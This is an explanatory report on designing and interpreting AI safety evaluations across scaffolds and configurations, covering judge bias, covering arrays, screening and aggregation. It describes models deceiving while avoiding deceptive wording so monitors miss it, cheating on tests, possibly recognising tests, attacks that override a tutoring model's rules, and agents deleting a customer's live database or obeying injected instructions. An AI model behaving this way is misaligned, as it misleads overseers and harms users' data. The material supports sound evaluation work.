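The comparison between the companies was much less reliable than these leads, as OpenAI acknowledged. One reason is that testers had built the tests around particular models. For a test of conflicting instructions, human attackers had found conversations that broke specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude. As OpenAI had expected, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3. Their high scores show that attacks designed for other models often failed on Claude, but they don't show whether Claude would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

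The bias from developing tests against one company's models doesn't always show up in the results. OpenAI developed almost all of its 13 scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Letting people attack each model directly removes much of this bias. In Gray Swan's public contests, participants attack models without knowing which ones they are, and can change their approach as they go. In the November 2026 contest, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But with this method, no two models face exactly the same attacks.

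Differences in access made the exchange harder to interpret. OpenAI used Claude through the public API, though both companies had relaxed some of their external safeguards. OpenAI's models also accept a "developer message", a separate layer of instructions that Claude lacked. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison to be fair. In a test where the model played a maths tutor who must not give away answers, adding the message raised o3's score above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Leaving it out was reasonable for ranking the models, but it understated how well OpenAI's models could do in a product.

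The automatic grader also distorted the results. In one test of resistance to attacks, Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader tended to mark a response wrong if it steered the user towards something harmless without openly refusing. For example, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 passed with a response that refused and then listed lawful ways to choose tenants. Opus 4 was marked as failing, though it listed much the same criteria and explained that the law required equal treatment, because it did not openly refuse. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

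### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using judges from several model families is an obvious remedy for a grader that works badly on some models. This works best if the judges make mistakes on different transcripts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. If a question has four options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they will match a third of the time. The study found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture. Correlation was also higher among more accurate models, which is a problem for evaluators because they usually want the most accurate models as judges.

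Some of the matching wrong answers may have little to do with shared training. One wrong option is often closer to the truth than the others, and a good model is more likely to choose it. The study lists this among the limitations of its measure.

The measure also doesn't transfer directly to grading. A judge deciding whether a transcript contains deception can miss it in only one way, so any two judges that both miss it will "agree". The evaluator needs to know how often both miss it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a broader measure that also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to each option. But this measure still describes how similarly two models answer questions, so it is indirect evidence about how they would judge an agent's work.

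A panel of judges can be much weaker than it appears if the judges make the same mistakes. For example, three judges might each miss 20 of 100 deceptive transcripts. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same transcript less than once on average. But if 12 of the transcripts contain a kind of deception that none of the judges recognises, the panel will miss at least those 12, even if a single vote is enough to raise an alarm. Adding a fourth judge that also fails to recognise this kind of deception won't help with them.

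Judges from different developers can share a blind spot because they are trained on much of the same public text, usually get the same instructions, and read the same transcript. If the instructions don't explain that a polite redirection counts as a refusal, every judge may misclassify it. If the transcript leaves out what the agent did on another machine, no judge can take that into account. Using a panel of judges fixes none of these problems unless the evaluator also varies the instructions and the evidence.

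Judges may also favour models like themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one part of the study, a Google model judged 38 open models from six developers on roughly 8,700 questions each. A judge could therefore favour a rival developer's model that makes similar mistakes. Choosing a judge from another developer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

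The style of Claude's refusals is enough to explain OpenAI's trouble with grading Claude, although the trouble looks like favouritism at first. Either cause would give the evaluator a distorted comparison.

A similar distortion can arise when graders read a model's reasoning. OpenAI noticed that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even when it was deceiving. If two models each deceive in 20% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of the cases in one and 60% in the other, the reported rates will be 18% and 12%. The second model will appear to deceive a third less often than the first.

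Evaluators can detect this by having people grade a sample of transcripts from each model, then calculating the judge's error rates separately for each, since overall accuracy can hide the difference. AISI did part of this for its cheating study. It checked its automated monitor against cases of cheating that people had found, so the check was limited to those cases. It described the published rates as lower bounds because the monitor might miss some cheating.

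People often read only the transcripts on which the judges disagree, which is efficient but can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make. They should also read a random sample of the transcripts that every judge passed.

### What must be run on the model itself

Attacks that work on one model family are worth trying on another. In OpenAI's tutoring test, many of the harder prompts worked on at least five of the seven models. The most effective prompt, in which the user calmly posed as a fellow tutor, worked on six of the seven. An attack library built by testing other developers' models can therefore save an evaluator a lot of time.

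A failed attack from such a library is much weaker evidence. The two best models in the tutoring test, o3 and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, had nearly opposite weaknesses. Sonnet resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message about helping a blind pupil, but gave in more easily to claims that the rules had changed. o3 resisted those claims but was more likely to accept the appeals. An evaluator who tested Sonnet only with the prompts that worked on o3 would have overestimated how hard Sonnet was to fool.

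Results from other model families can also show that a task is solvable, that a grader recognises the failure when it occurs, and that the failure is common enough to be worth looking for. They can't show how often it occurs in the model a company is about to release. The 20 cheating scores in Gray Swan's tracker range from under 1% to over 60%, so they are very little help in predicting another model's score.

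Before a release, outside researchers may have access only to the previous version, so they sometimes have to rely on its test results. Those results give a rough forecast at best. Someone who had used Claude Opus 5's cheating rate to predict that of Opus 5.5 would have guessed ten points too high, and the next forecast could just as easily be too low.

Before deciding whether to deploy, the developer has to run the ability tests, behaviour tests and safeguard attacks on the version it plans to release. It also has to check the judge's accuracy on that version's transcripts, since a judge that grades one model's transcripts accurately may make mistakes on another's.

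Results from other model families help developers interpret a pass. If nearly every other model cheats on a task and the new one doesn't, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the new model may have recognised the test, or a broken tool may have kept it from reaching the loophole. The transcripts from such an unusual pass deserve as careful a reading as those from a failure.

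## Choosing a set of configurations within a budget

A developer has to test the version it plans to release, but it can set that version up in many ways, and each setting it varies multiplies the number of runs. Three scaffolds, three sets of standing instructions, three sets of tools and three job lengths make 81 configurations. With 50 tasks per configuration and five repeats per task, the plan takes 20,250 runs.

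Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the 21,730 runs in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or $1.84 per run. At that price, the 81 configurations would cost about $37,000 for a single model. Some tests cost far more than others. Running one model on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, averaged over $450. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Long hacking tasks cost even more per run. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so five runs in each of 81 configurations would cost $68,000 for that one task.

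More expensive configurations often had little or no advantage in accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort didn't improve its accuracy. An evaluator who tries every level of every setting will therefore pay for many runs that add almost nothing, and needs a way to choose which configurations to test.

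### What limits a ranking of models

If the aim is to rank models, generalizability theory can show where extra runs would help. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for tests of people. A student's exam mark depends on the student, the questions asked and who marked the answers. The theory estimates how much each contributes to the spread of marks, which shows whether more questions or more markers would make the marks more dependable.

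Hardy, Azam and colleagues, in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to AI agents, with tasks in place of exam questions and scaffolds in place of markers. They used data from 22 benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For a single benchmark, their formula for how reliably it ranks models is:

reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

Here t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds, and every model attempts every task in every scaffold. The other four terms are variances, which measure spread:

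- **M, model variance**, is how much the models differ on average, across all tasks and scaffolds.
- **MT, model–task variance**, is how much particular tasks favour particular models.
- **MS, model–scaffold variance**, is how much particular scaffolds favour particular models.
- **R, the residual**, is everything else, including chance.

A reliability of 1 means that the scores reflect only lasting differences between the models, and 0 means that they don't reflect those differences at all. Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and R/(t × s) but not MS/s. With unlimited tasks, reliability is M ÷ (M + MS/s), and only adding scaffolds can raise it further.

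These are the results for the nine leaderboard benchmarks:

| Measure | Lowest benchmark | Highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability when ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Reliability when ranking models, whatever the scaffold | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| Inter-scaffold reliability | 0.151 | 0.852 |

The benchmarks ranked complete systems very reliably, but some ranked the underlying models very unreliably. Inter-scaffold reliability measures how closely two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks. It was lowest on Online Mind2Web, where an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest such gain on any of the nine benchmarks would be 0.097.

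The figures for single benchmarks are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard, which had the highest estimate. The CORE-Bench Hard result may not hold for newer models, because the scaffold mattered a lot when Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on a version of that benchmark.

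Reliability also depends on which models are compared, since closely matched models are harder to rank. In an extreme case, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, running each in three scaffolds on 100 software problems. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models in any one scaffold were within 5 points of each other. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. With gaps that small on 100 tasks, chance could account for some of the reversals.

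### Fifty runs per model

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 50 runs for each model, and that model variance is 1, model–scaffold variance 0.5, model–task variance 1 and residual variance 3.29. The residual variance is π²/3, the standard value for chance variation in pass-or-fail results, and the other numbers are invented. The variances are on a log-odds scale, where a score of 50% is 0 and a score of 73% is 1.

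| Scaffolds | Tasks in each | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |

Splitting 50 runs between two scaffolds produces a more reliable ranking than an unlimited number of runs in one. The ranking is most reliable with five scaffolds. With more than five, each scaffold has so few tasks that the choice of tasks starts to distort the ranking, and 25 scaffolds are no better than one.

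The table assumes that setting up a new scaffold uses none of the budget. If adding and checking each extra scaffold uses as much of the budget as ten runs, the best number of scaffolds falls to two or three, with a reliability of about 0.73. The formula also treats the scaffolds as a random sample of those the ranking is meant to cover. If an evaluator added three near-copies of the first scaffold, the formula would still count four scaffolds, even though together they would provide little more information than one.

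The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for ranking models across many kinds of agent work, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of leaderboard runs cost over $47,000 by their count. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

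### A good ranking can miss a failure

An evaluator who wants to find rare failures needs a different plan. Suppose one scaffold drops the safety instructions from every model's prompt, and all the models leak customers' data. Because the scaffold affects all of them equally, their ranking doesn't change. The formula therefore leaves out such shared effects, so reliability could be close to 1 while every system is unsafe.

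A rare failure also has little influence on an average. If a model sabotages its work in one task out of 300, its score may fall by a third of a point, which is unlikely to change its rank. Deployment decisions usually depend on whether a score is above or below some limit, so the score itself has to be reliable. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all the benchmarks.

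Testing can reveal a failure only if at least one run takes place under the conditions that trigger it. Software testers have worked for decades on how to choose runs that include those conditions.

### Covering every pair

A program may work on Windows and work with a certain network protocol, yet crash when a customer uses the two together. Testing every combination of settings would find the fault, but there are soon too many combinations to test. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a factory system with 20 controls that each have ten positions. The system has 10²⁰ combinations, but 180 well-chosen tests can include every pair of positions for any two controls. Testers call such a set of tests a covering array and the method pairwise testing.

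The 81 configurations at the start of this section come from four settings with three levels each. Nine of them cover every pair:

| Configuration | Scaffold | Standing instructions | Tools | Length of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single loop | None | Files only | Short |
| 2 | Single loop | Neutral | Email | Medium |
| 3 | Single loop | Urgent | Command line | Long |
| 4 | Planner | None | Email | Long |
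| 5 | Planner | Neutral | Command line | Short |
| 6 | Planner | Urgent | Files only | Medium |
| 7 | Developer's agent | None | Command line | Medium |
| 8 | Developer's agent | Neutral | Files only | Long |
| 9 | Developer's agent | Urgent | Email | Short |

For any two columns, each of the nine combinations of levels appears exactly once. If the system fails whenever it has urgent instructions and access to email, testing configuration 9 will reveal the failure.

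Pairwise testing works on ordinary software because one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more (NIST, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*). NIST, the US standards agency, calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial testing* adds that nobody has found a failure that needed more than six factors. In one web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value caused about 40% of failures, and pairs of values caused another 30%.

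They also report a trial on ten commercial projects. In each, one team chose its tests by hand and another used pairwise testing on the same program. The pairwise teams found 13% more defects in total and 2.4 times as many per hour. Justin Hunter, who ran the trial and co-wrote the article, had founded a company that sells tools for this kind of testing. No team picked its tests at random, so some of the advantage may come from trying more varied combinations rather than from the pairwise method itself.

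The nine configurations miss many failures that need three or more conditions. For example, none of them combines the planner, urgent instructions and a command line. They include only a third of all three-way combinations and a ninth of the four-way ones. Kuhn and colleagues mention one such failure in a medical device, which appeared only when four conditions held at once, including that exactly 31 days had passed. Covering every three-way combination of the four settings would take 27 configurations, and covering every four-way combination would take all 81.

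A failing run also doesn't show what caused the failure. If configuration 6 fails, any of its four levels or some combination of them could be the cause. The evaluator would have to change one setting at a time to find out.

### Failures that happen only sometimes

With a covering array, one test of each pair is enough only if the program does the same thing every time. But a language model might misbehave in only one run out of five, even under the conditions that trigger the failure. The table shows the chance of seeing such a failure at least once in a given task, depending on how many settings must be at particular levels to trigger it.

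| Plan | Runs | Failure needs two settings | Needs three | Needs all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine configurations, once each | 9 | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| The nine configurations, nine times each | 81 | 87% | 29% | 10% |
| 27 configurations that cover every triple, three times each | 81 | 87% | 49% | 16% |
| All 81 configurations, once each | 81 | 87% | 49% | 20% |

One pass through the nine configurations would usually miss the failure. Nine passes raise the chance of catching it to 87% if a pair of settings causes it. Running every configuration once takes the same number of runs, does equally well on pairs and does better on everything else. When outputs vary from run to run, it is therefore better to use extra runs to test new combinations than to repeat the same nine.

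The short list is still useful for finding failures that happen nearly every time, such as a scaffold that loses the standing instructions or a tool that the model can't call. It can catch these before the main test with only nine runs per task. A short list also makes sense when each configuration needs its own setup, such as a new environment that a person has to build.

### Trials on language models

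Few researchers have tried covering arrays on language models. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues knew of only two earlier attempts when they wrote *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. One, *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn and colleagues, 2023), replaced words in a sentence with synonyms and used pairwise testing to choose among the many possible versions. The other varied medical prompts.

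Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, changed its choice on multiple-choice questions when the answers were reordered. Four answers can appear in 24 orders. They chose six that together put any three of the answers in every possible relative order. In the four subjects where they could also run all 24, testing only the six identified between 78% and 100% of the questions on which the full set showed a change. That is a good result for about a quarter of the work, but they didn't compare it with six orders picked at random. They also found that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order, so some of the changes were probably due to chance.

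Safety testers also have to choose among many possible prompts. *ASTRAL* (2025) describes a tool that generates unsafe requests by combining topics with writing styles and persuasion techniques. Each added dimension, such as language, multiplies the number of requests, and the paper suggests using covering arrays to select a subset.

The most direct test so far is less favourable to pairwise testing. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied four fairly small open models that answer questions about pictures. They damaged the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. One model correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made together.

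Such failures were rare in any one run but affected many questions. Wan and Wang took the questions that two Qwen models had answered correctly in their clean form and with every single change. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined runs on these questions failed, yet 26–29% of the questions failed in at least one combination. Because they had run everything, Wan and Wang could then work out how many of the affected questions an evaluator would have found with only 25 runs per question:

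| How the evaluator chooses the 25 runs | Affected questions found (two Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke the other three models | About 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than the simple rule of starting with the most damaging changes. Wan and Wang tried 64 different arrays, and none matched that rule. The comparison somewhat understates the value of covering arrays, because it left out every question that a single change could break, and failures with a single cause are the ones an array is sure to catch. But an evaluator who has already tested each setting separately will already have found those failures, so the comparison still applies.

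The last row is the most useful for evaluators. They can use results from other models to decide what to test first in a new model, though not to estimate how often it fails. The method saves runs only if those results already exist. For 300 questions, testing a new model this way took 10,000 to 13,000 runs, while collecting the results from the other models would have taken 327,000 to 420,000. A developer that keeps the full results from each model it tests can use them to plan tests of the next one. But these were picture questions with mild failures, and nobody has shown that the order carries over as well for deception or sabotage.

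### Running the full grid

A full grid, which tests every combination of settings, is the simplest plan to interpret. It suits tests with few settings and cheap runs. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts, using a small Llama model on 100 questions. One part on its own scored 0.284 out of 1, while all five together scored 0.210. Testing only the bare model and the full scaffold would have missed the best setup.

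Even testing every combination can produce too little data to explain the results. The researchers had only one score for each of the 32 combinations, and when they tried to estimate how each pair of parts interacted, they concluded that the estimates fitted noise. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) has the same weakness, since it reports a single run of each of 144 combinations of agent, task, effort and other settings. Nobody can tell from one run whether an unusual result came from the combination or from chance.

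Testing half of the possible combinations is sometimes enough. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four optional parts of a coding agent. The researchers ran eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that no interaction between two parts could distort the estimated effect of any single part. With this design, however, some pairs of interactions can't be told apart. If parts 1 and 2 seem to help each other, the cause might instead be an interaction between parts 3 and 4. The researchers then used the first results to predict the best combination, which was not among the original eight, and ran it too. This follow-up run is often more useful than testing all the remaining combinations.

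### Screening first, then testing in depth

An evaluator can save runs for the configurations where failures appear by first running every configuration only a few times. For example, running each of the 81 configurations three times on a task takes 243 runs. If two settings together trigger a failure in 20% of runs, and nine configurations have both settings, the failure will almost certainly appear in at least one of the nine, and on average in four or five. Running those four or five another 40 times each brings the total to about 420 runs, compared with 3,240 for running all 81 configurations 40 times.

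Screening configurations with only a few runs saves budget but can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in only one configuration, and in 5% of its runs, three runs of that configuration have a 14% chance of revealing it, compared with 87% for 40 runs. Toxicologists take a similar risk when they drop a species after short studies. The evaluator can reduce the risk by reserving part of the second-stage budget for a random selection of configurations that passed the screen. If further testing reveals failures in these configurations, the screen used too few runs.

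Running fewer repeats or tasks to save money on a screen reduces the chance of seeing a failure by an amount the evaluator can calculate. Lowering the token limit, however, can hide a dangerous ability completely, since some hacking tasks became solvable only with tens of millions of tokens. A screen for abilities should therefore save money by using fewer repeats and keep the token limit high.

The failure rate should come from the second stage alone. A configuration enters that stage because at least one of its three runs failed, so its measured failure rate in the screen is at least 33%, even if its true rate is 20%.

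*ProbeAgent* (2026) provides some evidence that a screen should include several scaffolds. It used an automated search to collect failures of Claude Sonnet 5 in four scaffolds, then sorted the failures into kinds. Of the six pairs of scaffolds, four shared no kind of failure, one shared one kind and one shared two. But the search generated new tasks as it ran, so the scaffolds weren't all tested on the same tasks. One scaffold also timed out in 46% of its runs, compared with 12–13% for the others. Finally, the study didn't repeat the search within a scaffold, and a repeat might have found mostly different failures too.

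### Weighting by expected use

A developer that claims a system behaves acceptably in ordinary use needs a failure rate that reflects that use. Suppose 90% of customers use the system for office work, where it fails in 1% of runs, and 10% use it for long coding jobs, where it fails in 20%. The overall rate is 2.9%. An evaluator who weighted both uses equally would report 10.5%.

Giving every use a minimum number of runs, perhaps 30, and dividing the rest by each use's share of customers works better than dividing all the runs by share. Dividing them all by share measures the overall failure rate well but tests rare uses too little. A use with a 0.5% share would get five runs out of 1,000, and those five would miss a failure that occurs in 20% of its runs about a third of the time. When every use has a minimum, the evaluator weights the results by share to calculate the overall rate, so the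 extra runs in rare uses don't distort it. The shares need regular updates because they can change quickly, as the share of questions about elections did on Election Day.

Simple coverage scores can help an evaluator notice gaps in testing, but they are a poor measure of risk. For agents that must work with several models, *AgentAssay* (2026) defines model coverage as the number of models tested divided by the number the agent should support. It combines this with four other kinds of coverage so that a zero in any one makes the total zero, and it lets evaluators give more weight to the kinds that matter more. A developer could still reach full model coverage by running the agent once on each model, but would then have only a one in five chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 20% of one model's runs.

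To test a claim about misuse, the evaluator should spend most of the budget on the configurations where an attack seems most likely to succeed, including any that were weak in an earlier model. The evaluator should not weight configurations by expected use here, because an attacker will look for the one with the weakest safeguards, however few customers use it.

### When one configuration is enough

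A company that sells a system in one fixed form, and wants to show only that this product is safe, should spend its whole testing budget on that form. Tests with another scaffold would measure a system the company doesn't sell. The evaluator still has to vary the tasks and the users' behaviour, because both will vary among customers.

One configuration can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, if the model genuinely succeeds at the task in that configuration. Testing the same ability in four more scaffolds would add little, and the money would be better spent on attacking the version with safeguards.

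An evaluator may also drop a second configuration if a large enough pilot shows that the first finds every failure the second does. If the second configuration found only four failures in the pilot and the first found all four, the first could still be missing up to half of what the second would find, at 95% confidence. If the second found 30 and the first found all of them, the first is probably missing less than 10%.

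## Reading and reporting the combined results

Testing in several configurations produces several results, but a developer has to make one decision about release. That decision can depend on how the evaluator combines the results. The four common rules suit different purposes:

| Rule | What it measures | Purpose it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The failure rate across the configurations tested | Comparing models in the same set of scaffolds | Hides a configuration that fails often |
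| Average weighted by expected use | The failure rate that customers will meet | Showing acceptable behaviour in ordinary use | Depends on a forecast of use and gives rare uses little weight |
| Worst case | The rate in the configuration that fails most often | Ruling out misuse, or protecting every group of users | One unlucky score can set the result |
| Union of failures | Every different failure found in any configuration | Ruling out misuse, or deciding what to fix | Grows with every extra run, and includes false alarms |

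Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, provide data that show how much the choice matters. They rebuilt reported accidents with AI agents as 108 offline tests. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The test based on this accident gives an agent a project in which the routine software checks wipe the live database. Five models attempted every test three times. The table shows how often they caused the reported harm:

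| Model | All 108 tests | 43 tests with an untrusted instruction, such as text on a web page | 13 tests with a malicious or altered tool or package |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 7% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 9% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 28% | 67% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks much safer than Gemini on average, but the two did equally badly with malicious or altered components. A company whose agents install outside software should give that result more weight than the average, even though it comes from only about 39 runs per model. The averages also don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues chose accidents to cover many kinds, so a rare kind can count as much as a common one.

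The union is very different, with at least one of the five models causing the harm in 57 of the 108 tests. Wang and colleagues then tried older models and adjusted some of the tests, which raised the count to 96. Their headline figure of 89% is therefore the share of accidents they reproduced at least once. It shows that the accidents can happen again but doesn't measure how often they would.

### The chance of finding a failure

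Suppose a system has one particular failure, and configurations 1 to n find it with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one configuration finds it is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two configurations that each find the failure half the time will together find it 75% of the time.

An evaluator doesn't know in advance which failures a system has, so the more useful figure is the chance of finding a typical one. The formula usually overstates that chance, because some failures are harder to find than others. If one configuration has missed a failure, it is probably a hard one, and the next configuration is more likely to miss it too. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the effect for two methods of finding faults in software, A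 and B:

share missed by both = (average share missed by A × average share missed by B) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the same faults are hard for both methods. It is positive if faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

Take an invented system with 100 failures. Configuration A has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 of them and a 10% chance of finding each of the others, so it finds 50 on average. The evaluator can add any of three second tests, each of which would also find 50 by itself:

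| Second test | Covariance | Failures found by the pair, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration A again | +0.16 | 59 |
| A configuration whose strengths are unrelated to A's | 0 | 75 |
| A configuration that is strong where A is weak | −0.16 | 91 |

Repeating a method can never do better than the independence formula predicts, because the covariance of a method with itself can't be negative. This is the best theoretical argument for varying the configuration. But a second scaffold with the same grader and the same kind of task may miss nearly the same problems as the first, in which case using both will do little better than repeating the first.

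Littlewood and colleagues also warn against judging a method by the number of faults it finds. A method can find many faults that rarely matter and miss the few that cause most of the trouble. Evaluators who report a union should therefore say how often each failure occurs and how much harm it could do.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If the programs failed independently, a majority would almost never be wrong at the same time. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

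*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this idea. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

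The versions were individually very good, with six never failing and 23 right in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

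Many of the shared failures came from mistakes that several programmers made independently. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several mistakes that others also made.

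The same could happen with AI tests. Two teams may write completely different scaffolds and both fail to anticipate a model that hides its work on another machine. However, the experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that separate versions were useless. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that separate versions add some reliability, but no agreement about how much.

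Independence is hardest to check for rare failures. Two independent programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail together once in 100 million, so confirming independence would take hundreds of millions of runs. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. An AI evaluator who multiplies two small miss rates makes the same assumption with far less data.

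### Estimating what nobody saw

Overlap between two tests can also provide an estimate of the failures that both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 80, of which 20 have marks. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, then the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, so the lake has about 400. In general:

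estimated total = (number in first catch × number in second catch) ÷ number in both

Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document. It can fail badly, as it does in the drug survey, where the true total is known. Tests in rodents caught 43% of the human harms, tests in non-rodents caught 63%, and both caught 36%. The estimated total is 43 × 63 ÷ 36, or about 75% of the harms. Since the two groups of tests together caught 70%, the method suggests that they missed 5%, when they actually missed 30%.

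The estimate was too low because tests in the two species tended to detect the same harms. A large overlap makes both sets of tests look thorough, but it may only mean that some harms are easy to find. Harms that no animal can show, such as headaches, don't affect any of the three numbers, so the method can't count them.

The invented system with 100 failures shows the same error. Running configuration A twice finds 50 failures each time, with 41 found in both runs, so the estimated total is 61. The evaluator has found 59 and would conclude that only two remain, although 41 do. With a second configuration that tends to find the failures A misses, the overlap is 9 and the estimate is 278. The method can underestimate or overestimate the total, depending on a covariance that the evaluator doesn't know. Configurations with the same model and grader are more likely to produce an underestimate.

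Small numbers add to the problem. In the example of two setups and ten tasks, setup A passed two tasks and setup B passed five, with one in common, which gives an estimate of ten. If setup B had also passed task 7, the estimate would have dropped to six.

Studies of software inspection found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because its assumptions don't fully hold, and that a correction based on past experience improved the estimate. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An evaluator with two or three scaffolds should therefore treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep testing,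 but the evaluator shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low.

### More tests, more false alarms

Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator runs eight independent tests on a safe system, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the eight must meet a threshold of about 0.6%. Wang and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Any such correction makes real failures easier to miss, and before a release, missing a real failure is often worse than reporting a false one.

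Confirmation runs are usually a better solution. The evaluator keeps the loose threshold for the first round, then repeats any test that raised an alarm, using fresh runs. If an alarm counts only when it appears both times, the overall false-alarm rate for the eight tests falls from 34% to 2%. However, if each round detects a real failure 80% of the time, the two rounds together detect it only 64% of the time. Making the second round large enough to detect 95% of real failures raises the combined rate to 76%.

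These calculations apply to differences in rates, where chance can produce an apparent effect. They don't apply in the same way to testing whether a model can break into a server, because one genuine success shows that it can. The evaluator then has to check the transcript to confirm that the success was genuine, because a model that found a loophole in the test could use it again on every repeat.

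A matched control can show whether the supposed cause of a failure is the real one. Wang and colleagues built nearly all their tests in two versions that were meant to differ only in the hazard. In the Replit test, the models wiped the live data in about half the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs, where the software checks use a temporary database. Across all the tests, each model caused harm in at most 1% of control runs, compared with 18–33% of runs with the hazard, so general carelessness or a faulty grader can explain very little of the harm in the hazard runs.

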